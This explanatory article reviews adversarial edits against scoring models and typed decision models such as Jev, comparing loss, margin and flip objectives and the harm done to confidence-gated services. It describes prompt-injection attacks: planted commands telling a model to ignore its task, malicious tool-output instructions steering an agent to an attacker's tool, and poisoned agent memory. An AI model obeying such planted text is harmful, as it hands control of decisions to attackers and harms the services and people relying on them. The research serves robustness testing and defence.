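# Adversarial input edits that raise a scoring model's loss on the correct output

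## Scoring models, correct answers and adversarial edits

A scoring model is a machine-learning model that reads a text and returns a probability, a grade or a preference over a fixed set of outputs. Examples include spam filters and models that rank search results or grade other models' answers. An adversarial edit is a change to the text, chosen because it moves the model's output away from the correct answer, even though a careful human would still give the same answer as before. Researchers use these edits to measure robustness, which is how well a model's output withstands deliberate attempts to change it. An edit can raise the model's loss on the correct answer, a number that grows as the model moves away from that answer, without changing the label it returns. For example, if an edit to a spam message lowers a filter's probability for "spam" from 0.98 to 0.60, the filter still returns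 the right label, but its loss has increased.

### Four kinds of scoring model

The text classifier is the oldest of the four kinds. A developer further trains a general language model, such as BERT, on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting news stories by topic. The resulting model performs only that task and returns one probability per label.

A reward model returns a single number for a prompt and a response, and a higher number means a better response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, by reinforcing the responses that score well, and to pick the best of several drafts. One score on its own is neither right nor wrong, so correctness lies in the order of two scores. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, describe the usual training: each example holds a chosen and a rejected response to the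 same prompt, and the training objective turns their scores into a probability that the chosen one is better,

P(chosen) = exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + exp(s₋)),

where s₊ and s₋ are the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give about 0.73. Tamber and colleagues put search models that score passages for relevance in the same family, because the failure has the same form: an irrelevant passage, or a rejected response, comes out on top.

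The third kind is a general language model used as a judge. The developer describes the case in a prompt, lists the possible verdicts and asks for one. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), so the developer can read the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the verdicts, such as "A" and "B", and rescale them to add up to one, without having the model write anything.

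Typed decision models, the newest kind of scoring model, are language models that return probabilities over options, levels or yes/no answers that the developer defines. They don't write text. The best known is Jev, which the startup TypeSafe AI released on September 15, 2026. Unlike a conventional classifier, Jev works across many topics without further training, according to Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about*. The developer sends the question with each request, so the same model can check a comment for spam and then route a support ticket.

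A request to Jev contains the content to be judged, which TypeSafe calls the state, and one or more questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three types of question. A Choice question picks from a list of options, and a Score question places the state on a scale of ordered levels. Both return the full set of probabilities and a confidence value. The answer to a Score question is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if levels 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the score is 1.6. A Noul question asks whether a statement is true and returns one number between 0 and 1.

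Competitors including Cloudflare, Amazon and OpenAI quickly built models of the same design, according to Understanding AI. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) covers Microsoft's competing model, Microsoft-Decision-1.

### Three preprints on one vendor's model

Three preprints from 2026 supply much of the evidence on how typed decision models behave under attack, and all three attack Jev.

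In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 862 questions and attacked Jev's correct decisions with twelve kinds of edit, including misspellings, synonyms, inserted arguments, planted commands and reordered options. They then sent the edited requests found by searching on Jev to eleven other typed decision models.

In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) took questions on knowledge, reasoning and tool choice from seven datasets and added short, natural-sounding background sentences that turned correct decisions into wrong ones. They tested four systems: Jev, the open decision models OpenSourceJev and Von, and a plain Qwen language model whose decisions they read from its option probabilities, as with the judges above.

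*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) looked for short suffixes that change Jev's confident correct answers to wrong ones. It used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutates a pool of candidates and keeps the best. Some of the suffixes also worked on documents and questions not used in the search.

These recent preprints focus on one vendor's model, and both the papers and the model are still changing. Liu and colleagues note that the first version of *JevAdvBench* tested only single, fixed edits. A later version tested twelve adaptive attacks, and its figures are the relevant ones here. Hu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both tested Jev 1.13.0. TypeSafe AI's blog post *Jev* announces an improved version, 1.14.0, and the published rates can't be assumed to apply to it without a new test. Liu and colleagues reported their suffixes to TypeSafe through its security channel before publishing.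 A follow-up, *VisualJevBench* (2026), extends the attacks to images, again on Jev.

A comparison in *JevOut* suggests that the problem extends beyond one company's product. OpenSourceJev and the plain Qwen scorer use the same weights, from a small Qwen model that TypeSafe did not train, and differ only in how the software reads an answer from them. Xu and colleagues redirected 72.6% of OpenSourceJev's correct decisions and 64.9% of the plain Qwen scorer's.

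The idea is much older than these models. Researchers first showed that a small change to a picture can alter the label an image classifier gives it, even when the picture's content stays the same. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang applied this to text. They added distracting sentences to the passages of a reading-comprehension test without changing the right answers, and the models' performance dropped substantially, as Xu and colleagues recount. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018, made the choice of edit systematic. According to Tamber and colleagues, it proposes the token replacements most likely to do damage by using the model's gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change at each point of the input. From 2024 researchers also attacked language models used as judges. Raina and colleagues optimised short universal phrases that altered a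 judge's assessment of the text they were attached to. The phrases also worked on other judges, and they affected absolute grades more than comparisons between two texts.

### Reference answers and the attacker's goal

Measuring any of this requires a reference answer, which is the output taken as correct for a given input. A classifier's reference answer is a label, and a reward model's is a preference between two responses. A Score question also needs a tolerance. Hu and colleagues count a decision as correct if the weighted average lies within half a level of the reference answer, so the 1.6 above is correct when the reference answer is 2 and wrong when it is 1.

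The 862 reference answers in *JevAdvBench* are taken as correct, but most were not established independently of Jev. People reviewed or settled 185, a program computed 50, and a panel of three language-model agents decided 41. The remaining 586 are answers that Jev gave consistently over ten runs. When Hu and colleagues audited the 591 labels that had originally come from Jev, a blind panel of agents agreed with 584, and five of the seven disputed labels proved wrong and were corrected. Using Jev's own answers as references still probably overstates its accuracy on unedited questions, which they put at 92.9%. It affects the attack results less, because every counted attack starts from a decision that already matches the reference answer.

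The reference answer must also still be correct after the edit. If someone adds a sentence that changes what a customer is asking for, the developer should want the model's decision to change. In one example, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards she can make per day, and the right option is the one about limits. Hu and colleagues append a flawed argument that the question must really concern the account balance, and Jev then picks the balance option with a confidence of at least 0.96. The reference answer still holds because the customer's question has not changed, and a human support agent would still file it under limits.

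Extra text can hurt a model without any attacker. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* observed at launch that superfluous information lowers Jev's accuracy. Selection makes an edit adversarial, and Xu and colleagues measured how much it contributes. Jev moved to the wanted wrong option in 11 of 508 decisions when a language model wrote one natural background sentence per item without knowing which option that was. The number rose to 312 when the search could try up to 64 additions per item and build on the promising ones.

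An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as "approve" for a fraudulent insurance claim, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. Xu and colleagues ran only targeted attacks. Before the search began, they chose as the target the wrong option that the model gave the highest probability on the unedited input, and they did not count a move to any other wrong option as a success. Six of the twelve methods in *JevAdvBench* are targeted. The distinction disappears when there are only two possible outputs, as with yes/no questions or a reward model comparing two responses, because only one of them is wrong.

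When there are more than two options, an edit can make a model choose a wrong answer that isn't the one the attacker wanted. On CLM v0.1, an open model that works by similarity between texts, added context and arguments made 54.4% of correct decisions wrong, and planted commands did the same to 48.9%. But such edits produced the attacker's chosen answer only 24.3% of the time. Hu and colleagues attribute this to similarity models not following instructions.

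### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in how much of the model they can observe, and three levels cover most of the literature.

At the highest level of access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The attacker can then compute both the probabilities and the gradients that HotFlip requires. Attackers normally have this access to open models.

At the next level of access down, the attacker sends text to the model and gets back probabilities or scores. The attacker can use these to measure progress before the decision changes. For example, an edit that lowers the probability of the correct option from 0.97 to 0.80 is visibly better than one that leaves it at 0.97. Jev's public interface provides this level of access. It exposes no weights or tokenizer, as Liu and colleagues point out, but it returns a probability for every option because its customers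 want one.

At the lowest level only the chosen label comes back. The edits that reached 0.80 and 0.97 now look the same.

Access to a model is different from access to an application built on it. The sender of an email usually doesn't see the probabilities that the recipient's software gets from Jev, but can open an account with TypeSafe, write a similar question and search for edits there. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the public interface and uses an ordinary language model to propose edits. An attacker may not even need to query the target model if edits found on another model can be reused. The requests that Hu and colleagues optimised against Jev flipped between 34.0% and 51.7% of the correct decisions of eight open models that were not used in the search.

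In nine of the twelve methods in *JevAdvBench*, the attacker edits only the state, which in practice might be a support ticket or a web page. The other three require control over the answer options, which the developer normally writes, so an attacker is less likely to be able to use them.

### The attack success rate

Most studies summarize their results with an attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct decisions that the attack makes wrong under a stated protocol. The rate excludes decisions that were already wrong, since the attack cannot make them wrong. It depends a good deal on the protocol, as the published rates for Jev show.

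| Preprint | Decisions counted | What counts as success | Rate on Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | every pairing of a correctly answered question with one of twelve methods, if the edit preserved the answer | any wrong answer | 46.3% |
| Hu and colleagues | correctly answered questions | at least one method produces a wrong answer | 91.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | 508 correct decisions from seven datasets | the one wrong option fixed in advance | 61.4% |
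| Liu and colleagues | 180 correct and confident decisions from nine datasets | a correct "yes" becomes "no" | 32% |

The first two rows come from the same experiment. The lower figure is an average over weak and strong methods, including a reordering of the options that flipped only 2.4% of decisions. The higher figure assumes an attacker who can try all twelve methods and keep whichever works, so it is a better estimate of the risk from a determined attacker. Both figures are far above the noise floor, the rate at which identical, unedited requests come back wrong, which Hu and colleagues measured at 0.17%.

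Rates for different models are also hard to compare, because each model is attacked only on the decisions it got right. Xu and colleagues started from 700 test items and could attack 508 decisions on Jev but only 285 on the plain Qwen scorer. Qwen's rate was 64.9% and Jev's was 61.4%, but this does not establish that Qwen is less robust, since the decisions it originally got right may well have been the easier ones.

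The preprints disagree most about planted commands. Liu and colleagues added standard injection phrases from earlier research to emails and found that no correct answer changed in 10,240 paired tests. Hu and colleagues report that commands to ignore the task and return a given answer flipped 92.0% of correct decisions. They found their commands through an adaptive search, which explains only part of the gap, because about a quarter of their command-type edits worked on the first attempt, before any search. The two teams also used different questions and wordings, and Hu and colleagues used a language model to tailor each command to its question. These differences may explain the rest of the gap.

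## Loss on the correct answer, margin and label flips

Attack success rates count only flips, the decisions that turn from correct to wrong. An attacker who has not yet found a flip needs another measure to tell which candidate edit is closest to causing one. Several measures can do this, but they don't always rank the same edit first.

### Four objectives

Suppose a model chooses among k options and returns a probability for each. Let y be the reference answer, p(y) the probability the model gives y after the edit, and p(j) the probability it then gives any other option j.

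The flip indicator records only whether the decision is wrong:

flip = 1 if some other option has a higher probability than y, and 0 otherwise.

During a search it stays at 0 until an edit works.

The negative log-probability of the reference answer changes with every shift in p(y):

loss = −ln p(y).

Machine-learning papers usually call this the cross-entropy loss. It is 0 when the model assigns the reference answer a probability of 1, and grows without limit as p(y) approaches 0. In the earlier spam example, it rises from 0.02 to 0.51. The loss depends only on p(y), so it doesn't show how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options.

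The margin compares the reference answer with its strongest rival:

margin = p(y) − max p(j), taken over all options j other than y.

The margin is positive when the model's decision is correct and negative when it is wrong, so the attacker tries to lower the margin. Some researchers subtract the logarithms of the two probabilities instead. This log margin always has the same sign as the plain margin.

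On an ordered scale, the natural objective is the distance between the model's average level and the correct one:

distance = |average level − y|.

Unlike the loss, the distance depends on where the probability goes. Suppose the reference answer is level 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, and an edit lowers its probability by 0.3. The distance grows by 0.3 if that probability moves to level 3 and by 1.2 if it moves to level 0, but the loss is the same in both cases. Averaging can also hide an error. If a model splits its probability equally between levels 0 and 2, the average is 1. The distance from a reference answer of 1 is then zero, even though the model gives level 1 no probability and the loss is infinite.

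### When the loss determines the decision

A model that returns its most probable option is always right when its loss on the correct answer is low enough, and always wrong when that loss is high enough.

If the loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), p(y) is above 1/2. The other options together have a probability below 1/2, so none is more probable than y, and the decision is correct.

If the loss is above ln k, then p(y) is below 1/k. The other k − 1 options share more than (k − 1)/k of the probability, so their average is above 1/k. At least one of them is therefore more probable than y, and the decision is wrong.

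A loss between ln 2 and ln k does not determine whether the model predicts y, because the prediction also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other outputs. If one of them holds all of it, that output has probability above 1/2 and is predicted instead of y, but if they share it equally, each has less than 1/k and the model still predicts y.

This undecided range grows with the number of options. It runs from 0.69 to 1.39 for four options, to 2.30 for ten and to 6.91 for a thousand. The range disappears with two options because ln k then equals ln 2.

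Suppose a model assigns probabilities to four options and an attacker is choosing between two edits. Edit A lowers the correct option's probability to 0.34, but two rivals split most of the rest and neither overtakes it. Edit B leaves the correct option at 0.45 but gives one rival 0.50. Edit A therefore causes the higher loss, but only edit B flips the label.

| Quantity | Edit A | Edit B | Edit ranked higher |
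|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, correct option first | 0.34, 0.33, 0.32, 0.01 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.03, 0.02 | |
| Flip | 0 | 1 | B |
| Loss | 1.08 | 0.80 | A |
| Margin | +0.01 | −0.05 | B |
| Distance, if the options are levels 0 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.62 | A |

A search that maximises the loss keeps edit A and builds on it, although only edit B changes the chosen option. A researcher who then tests only the edit with the highest loss will overestimate the model's robustness.

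The last row applies only if the four options are levels on a scale and the correct level is 0. Both edits then produce a wrong answer under the half-level tolerance that Hu and colleagues use, because both averages are more than half a level from 0. Edit A is more damaging in that case. The right objective therefore depends on how the software turns probabilities into a decision.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) generalises the four-option case to k options. One edit gives every option a probability close to 1/k, with the correct one slightly ahead. Another leaves the correct option just under 1/2 and one rival just over it. The first edit's loss is close to ln k, which grows with the number of options, while the second's stays near ln 2. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will therefore choose the first edit, even though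 only the second flips the decision.

Robey and colleagues explain why cross-entropy's success in training does not carry over to attacks. Every wrong decision has a loss of at least ln 2, so the loss divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the flip indicator. Lowering this bound during training limits the number of errors, but raising it in an attack does not guarantee that any error will occur.

The margin does give the attacker a guarantee. Robey and colleagues prove that if the lowest margin over all allowed edits is negative, the edit that produces it causes a flip, and if it is not negative, no allowed edit does. In practice a search tries only some of the allowed edits, so one that ends with a positive margin may have missed an edit that causes a flip. Robey and colleagues used this result to build an image attack that runs a separate search towards each wrong class and keeps the best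 outcome. On image classifiers trained to resist attacks, the attack matched AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks.

With only two options, all the graded objectives rank edits in the same order. The single rival has probability 1 − p(y), so every objective becomes a function of p(y) alone:

- loss = −ln p(y)
- margin = 2p(y) − 1
- log margin = ln p(y) − ln(1 − p(y))
- distance, for a yes/no question = 1 − p(y)

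Whenever p(y) falls, the loss and the distance rise and the two margins fall. An edit that is better for the attacker by one of these measures is therefore better by all of them. This holds for yes/no questions and for a reward model's preference between two responses, where the loss is −ln P(chosen).

### Answers of several tokens

Some language models used as judges give their verdict in words that take up several tokens. The loss on an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ is then a sum:

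loss = −ln p(y₁ | text) − ln p(y₂ | text, y₁) − … − ln p(yₙ | text, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

To compute each term, the researcher gives the model the correct tokens up to that point and takes the negative log of the probability it assigns to the next correct token. The terms sum to the negative log-probability of the whole answer.

When a model generates its answer, each new token instead follows the tokens the model has already produced. If the first token is wrong, the model never reaches the position where the second term of the sum applies. The loss can therefore fall while the generated answer gets worse, or rise while it gets better.

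Suppose the reference answer has two tokens. Before an edit, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.55 and the second, given the first, 0.80. After the edit, these probabilities are 0.45 and 0.99, and one wrong first token has the remaining 0.55. The probability of the full answer rises from 0.440 to 0.446, so the loss falls from 0.82 to 0.81. But a model that always generates its most probable token now starts with the wrong one, so the edit flips the generated answer even though it lowers the loss.

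The ln 2 bound still holds for such a model. A product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor, so if the whole answer has a probability above 1/2, every token in it must too, given the tokens before it. The model will therefore generate exactly that answer. The upper bound is of little use because the number of possible token sequences is enormous. An answer of ten tokens with a probability of 0.6 each has a loss of 5.1, and the model would still generate it.

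Judges whose verdicts are single tokens, such as "A" and "B", do not have this problem. Models that reason in writing before answering pose another difficulty, because their probabilities at the first token may differ from those after the reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe InnerJev, a system that trains a model to give at the first token the probabilities it would otherwise reach after reasoning.

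### What attacks on typed decision models maximise

The three preprints on Jev use three different objectives, and none of them maximises −ln p(y) directly.

Hu and colleagues use a different objective for each type of question. For a choice among options, they maximise the highest probability among the other options minus that of the reference answer, which is the margin with its sign reversed. For a yes/no question, they maximise the distance between the probability of "yes" and the correct value (1 for yes, 0 for no). For a question about levels, they maximise the distance defined above. In 56 yes/no and level questions, the correct answer is a range, such as any level between 1 and 2. The distance is then zero inside the range and measured to the nearest end outside it.

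With each of these objectives, the decision becomes wrong at a known value. A choice between options is wrong when the reversed margin rises above 0, and a choice of level is wrong when the distance exceeds the half-level tolerance. A yes/no decision is already wrong at a probability of exactly 0.5, which supports neither answer.

Hu and colleagues rank candidate edits first by whether the model's answer is wrong and then by the objective. With their objectives, the first criterion changes nothing, because every wrong answer already scores higher than every correct one. If they had used −ln p(y), it would matter. In the four-option case, it would put edit B ahead of edit A, even though A has the higher loss.

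Xu and colleagues maximise the log margin of their preselected wrong option, the target t, over everything else:

target log margin = ln p(t) − ln max p(j), taken over all options j other than t.

They add a small constant to both probabilities to keep the logarithms finite. They point out that maximising p(t) alone would not be enough, because another option may still have a higher probability. For example, an edit that raises the target's probability from 0.10 to 0.40 fails if another option has a probability of 0.45.

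In one example, a question about climate ethics, Jev initially gave the correct option a probability of 0.97. Adding one sentence raised the probability of the target, a wrong option, to 0.54. The target's log margin was at most −3.5 before the edit, since no wrong option could have had a probability above 0.03, and at least 0.16 afterwards. The loss on the correct option rose from 0.03 to at least 0.78.

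The choice of target can reverse the ranking of two edits. If the target in the four-option case is the second option, edit B is better, with a target log margin of 0.11 compared with −0.03 for edit A. If the target is the third option, edit A is better, with −0.06 compared with −2.81 for edit B. Edit B still makes the model choose a wrong option, but not the third.

Taking logarithms can also change which of two near misses ranks as closer to a flip. Suppose one edit leaves four options with probabilities 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 and 0, and another leaves them with 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, where the correct option is listed first. The plain margin is smaller for the second edit, at 0.20 against 0.25. The log margin depends on the ratio of the top two probabilities and is smaller for the first edit, where the correct option is 1.7 times as probable as its rival instead of twice as probable. Both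 measures identify flips correctly, but they can lead a search to try different edits before it finds one.

Liu and colleagues try to turn a correct "yes" into "no" by maximising the probability of "no". On a single document, this ranks suffixes exactly as the loss on the correct answer, −ln p(y), would, because there are only two options. They then subtract 0.0025 for each token in the suffix, to favour shorter suffixes.

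Like Hu and colleagues, they rank edits that flip the answer above all others, and here the rule does change the order. A 32-token suffix that brings "no" to 0.53 scores 0.45 after the deduction, while a 5-token suffix that brings it to 0.49 scores about 0.48. The search would prefer the shorter suffix on score alone, even though it does not flip the answer.

To find a suffix that works on many documents, Liu and colleagues average the probability of "no" over ten of them. This average is only a rough guide to the number of flips. If "no" has a probability of 0.45 on nine documents and 0.99 on the tenth, the average is just above 0.50 but one answer has flipped. If it has a probability of 0.55 on six documents and 0.05 on four, the average is 0.35 but six answers have flipped. Averaging the loss, −ln p(y), would be a worse guide because the loss has no upper limit, so one document with p(y)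 near zero could outweigh the other nine.

### Vanishing gradients on confident decisions

The preference for margins comes from research on image classifiers, where cross-entropy caused a separate problem. Attackers usually had the model's weights and followed the gradient of the objective, so its slope mattered as well as how it ranked candidates.

A classifier first computes a raw score for each option, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities:

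p(i) = exp(z(i)) / (exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(k))).

Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the input, the gradient of the loss is

∇loss = −(1 − p(y)) ∇z(y) + the sum of p(j) ∇z(j) over all options j other than y.

When the model is confident and correct, p(y) is close to 1 and every other p(j) is close to 0, so every term in the gradient nearly vanishes. The factor in front of ∇z(y) is 0.03 at p(y) = 0.97 and 0.000001 at p(y) = 0.999999. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, they eventually round such a small gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if a small change to the image would flip the decision.

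The log margin avoids this. The denominator is the same for all options, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

ln p(y) − ln p(j) = z(y) − z(j).

The gradient of this difference is ∇z(y) − ∇z(j). Its two terms have factors of 1 and −1 however confident the model is.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that vanishing gradients had made defensive distillation, a weak defence, look strong. Earlier tests had found that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, such as 100, and removes the division when the network is in use. The logits are then about 100 times larger than normal, and the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1.

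According to Carlini and Wagner, the gradients in those tests had mostly rounded to zero. One of the failed attacks, a targeted search that used cross-entropy, worked again when they divided the logits by the same constant or replaced the loss with a margin between logits. Their own attacks, which used the logit margin, succeeded on every image they tried. Rounding doesn't explain every failure, because a faster one-step attack still failed after the division, for reasons they could not explain.

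They also compared seven objectives on ordinary, undefended networks and describe cross-entropy, until then the most common suggestion, as the worst. On handwritten digits, cross-entropy found an adversarial image every time but generally needed larger changes than the logit margin. A margin between probabilities had a lower success rate. With a wrong class chosen at random as the target, it succeeded on between 44% and 74% of images, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within their valid range, while the logit margin succeeded on all of them. A margin between probabilities is as flat near 0 and 1 as the probabilities themselves, so the benefit came from measuring the margin between logits.

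Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, isolated the effect by dividing one published image classifier's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. This does not change which logit is largest, so the model's decisions stay the same. In the original model, nearly all entries of the cross-entropy gradient were zero and a standard attack achieved little. Dividing the logits made the same attack a much more accurate measure of the model's robustness.

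The logit margin also changes when the logits are rescaled, so extreme scaling could in principle disrupt it too. Croce and Hein therefore divided the margin by another difference between logits:

DLR = −(z(y) − max z(j)) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. They call this the difference of logits ratio. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. The formula needs at least three options, so it can't be used on yes/no questions.

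They then ran the same improved gradient attack with each objective on 43 image models. Average robust accuracy, the share of test images for which the attack found no adversarial image, was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the logit margin and 48.5% with the ratio. Cross-entropy therefore overstated the models' robustness by about five percentage points. On a second group of models, trained to resist a different kind of image change, the objectives performed almost equally.

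For text, saturation matters when the attacker has the weights. If the gradient has rounded to zero, a method such as HotFlip cannot use it to rank token replacements. The searches on Jev use no gradients, so a near-zero gradient does not affect them as long as the returned probabilities have enough digits to tell the candidates apart.

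## Harm from a higher loss when the label does not change

An edit that raises the loss can do harm even if the model still returns the right label, because many services also use the probability. Some services act automatically on confident decisions and send the rest to a human reviewer, which Hu and colleagues call a confidence gate. Others average a model's scores into a grade or use them as rewards in training.

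For example, a service might send a yes/no answer to a reviewer when the probability of "yes" is between 0.3 and 0.7, and act on it otherwise. If the correct answer is "yes", there are three possible outcomes:

- Above 0.7 (a loss below 0.36), the service acts on the correct answer.
- Between 0.3 and 0.7 (a loss from 0.36 to 1.20), a person decides.
- Below 0.3 (a loss above 1.20), the service acts on the wrong answer.

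The label flips at a probability of 0.5, in the middle of the review band, so a flip alone changes nothing for this service. An edit that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.65 has the same practical effect as one that lowers it to 0.45, although only the second edit flips the label.

An attacker can therefore aim either to make the service act on a wrong answer or to push correct answers below the threshold so that people have to handle cases the service would otherwise settle itself. Hu and colleagues call the second goal review load.

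### Coverage and selective risk

Two rates measure these harms. Coverage is the share of answers whose confidence still reaches the threshold, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage = P(confidence ≥ threshold)

selective risk = P(wrong, given confidence ≥ threshold)

Their product is the share of all requests that end in a wrong automated action.

Hu and colleagues measured both rates for Jev at a threshold of 0.8. They used Choice and Score questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack, and excluded yes/no questions because their answers have no separate confidence value. Without an attack, coverage was 99.4% and none of the executed answers was wrong. Under attack, coverage fell to 58.7% and 23.5% of the executed answers were wrong. Out of every 100 attacked requests, about 41 went to a reviewer, 45 led to a correct automated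 action and 14 (13.8%) led to a wrong one.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 such requests a day, and reviewers normally see about 60 of them. If attackers edit 1,000 of the requests, reviewers see about 470, nearly eight times as many.

A stricter threshold reduces errors but increases the reviewers' work. At a threshold of 0.99, 7.9% of Jev's executed answers were still wrong, and coverage was 37.7%. About 3% of attacked requests therefore end in a wrong automated action, and people have to handle more than 60%.

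The balance between the two harms depends on the edit. Commands to ignore the task left coverage at 42.1%, and 98.1% of the executed answers were wrong. Flawed arguments had a similar effect, with coverage of 33.3% and a selective risk of 81.6%. But when Hu and colleagues edited a wrong option's description to tell the model to prefer that option, coverage fell to 44.8% while selective risk was only 1.8%. This edit flipped 21.1% of correct decisions, so most of the answers sent to reviewers were probably still right. It is one of the weaker attacks by success rate, but it more than halved the number of decisions the service could automate. It requires control over the text of the options, unlike replacing words with synonyms, which lowered coverage to 78.6% with almost no confident errors.

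These figures may understate the danger to review queues, because the searches were optimized for wrong answers and the lost coverage was a side effect. A search optimized for low confidence could probably push more correct answers below the threshold.

### Lost confidence and confident errors

Models with similar attack success rates can behave very differently behind a gate. Hu and colleagues tested eight open models with the edits they had found on Jev, using the same 0.8 threshold. The table shows Jev and four of those models.

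| Model | Attack success rate | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong automated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider-4B | 51.0% | 78.5% | 42.5% | 33.3% |
| StartLux 4B-Instant | 39.4% | 70.7% | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Jev | 46.3% | 58.7% | 23.5% | 13.8% |
| Von 1.3 | 42.1% | 49.8% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Kev-4B | 41.7% | 51.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

The success rate covers all three question types, while the other columns cover only questions the model had answered correctly and confidently. Even so, Kev-4B and StartLux differ greatly. The edits flipped about 40% of correct decisions on both, but StartLux produced seven times as many wrong automated actions. Kev-4B's confidence usually fell under attack, so the gate caught most of its errors.

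This protection requires more human review. Under attack, a service using Kev-4B would send 49.0% of these requests to reviewers, compared with 29.3% for StartLux. If reviewers always decide correctly, Kev-4B is still cheaper when a wrong automated action costs more than about 1.3 times as much as a review. That is likely for payments or account closures, but perhaps not for sorting support tickets.

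Hu and colleagues also set example limits of at most 10% wrong automated actions and at least 60% coverage. Jev met neither limit. Only CLM v0.1 met both, but it answered 51.3% of the unedited questions correctly.

### Averaged grades and rewards

Without a threshold, even small shifts can matter. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight typed decision models as judges that pick the better of two answers. They added cues that should not affect the verdict, such as a fake citation, an emotional tone or a claim that most people prefer one answer. In another test, they swapped the order of the two answers.

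In these four tests, the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts. Its verdict flipped about as often. Chance explains little of this, since the median model's probability moved by only 0.003 on average when Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompt again. They point out that these shifts matter when a developer uses the probability as a reward. A chatbot trained on that reward could learn to add any cue that raises the probability, even one that never changes a verdict.

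An attacker can also shift an average without making any single answer count as wrong. Under the half-level tolerance for Score questions, an answer of 2.4 counts as correct when the reference answer is 2. If someone edits 100 documents so that each score rises from 2.0 to 2.4, the attack success rate is zero but the average score rises by 0.4. Accidental shifts would partly cancel out across the documents, but an attacker can choose edits that all push the score the same way.

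### A doubled probability with few extra flips

A large relative change in a probability may have little practical effect. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) adapted 510 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a software tool's output contains malicious instructions for an AI agent. In each case, Jev chose between finishing the user's task, calling the user's tool again and calling the tool the attacker wanted. The attacker could change only part of the latest tool output.

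The benchmark's original malicious text lowered the mean probability of the correct action by 0.084. About half of the lost probability went to the attacker's tool, whose mean probability rose by 0.043, and the rest to the repeated call. Jev chose the attacker's tool in only nine cases.

Wu and Lim then ran a search guided by the probabilities Jev returned. For each case, they tried 24 variations of the text, drawn from 72 combinations of opening phrases, closing phrases and repetitions, and kept a variation only if it raised the probability of the attacker's tool by at least 0.01. On average, the highest probability found for that tool in each case rose from 0.043 to 0.084. They then sent each selected text five more times and counted a success if at least three calls chose the attacker's tool. By that measure, successes rose only from 9 cases (1.8%) to 18 (3.5%).

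The doubling also overstates the damage to the correct action. On the fresh calls, the search raised the mean probability of the attacker's tool by 0.035 but lowered that of the correct action by only 0.019. The other 0.016 came from the probability of the repeated tool call.

Few of the wrong choices would have passed a confidence gate. Jev chose the attacker's tool with a confidence of at least 0.7 in 0.2% of calls both before and after the search, all from a single case. The search tried only a few fixed wordings, which may be one reason its success rate is far below those in *JevAdvBench*.

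### Selecting edits by success or by loss

A success rate may also not show how much damage the successful edits do. The clearest evidence comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, rather than from scoring models. In *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied false entries in the memory that an agent keeps between tasks. Their loss is the share of a task's requirements that the agent fails to meet, not −ln p(y). They ran each task with clean memory and with edited memory. The loss gap is the average difference in loss between the two.

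Zou and colleagues compared ways of choosing edits from one fixed set of candidates. Selecting for success raised the attack success rate by 17.8 percentage points over random selection, but the loss gap by only 0.013. Selecting for loss raised the gap by 0.100 and kept most of the gain in success rate.

The two criteria can give different results because a success rate counts every failure equally. Suppose each task has three requirements, and the loss is the fraction of them that the agent misses. Two edits each spoil 20 out of 100 tasks, so both have a success rate of 20%. If the first edit makes the agent miss one requirement in each spoiled task, the average loss rises by 0.07. If the second makes it miss all three, the average loss rises by 0.20.

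A success rate also leaves out the tasks on which an edit helps. In one test by Zou and colleagues, an earlier attack called DrunkAgent had a success rate of 10.6%, yet the average loss was 0.136 lower than with clean memory.

These effects may not be the same size in scoring models, because a single decision doesn't have a list of requirements that the model could miss. But label flips also vary in severity. An edit counts as a success whether it raises a wrong option's confidence to 0.55 or to 0.95, but only the 0.95 result would pass a confidence threshold of 0.8.

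### Whether initial confidence protects a decision

A gate would be safer if confident decisions were hard to attack. They should be somewhat harder, because the attacker must reduce the log margin by more to change the decision. With two options, a decision made at a probability of 0.6 reaches the flip point when the log margin falls by 0.41, while one made at 0.9 requires a fall of 2.20.

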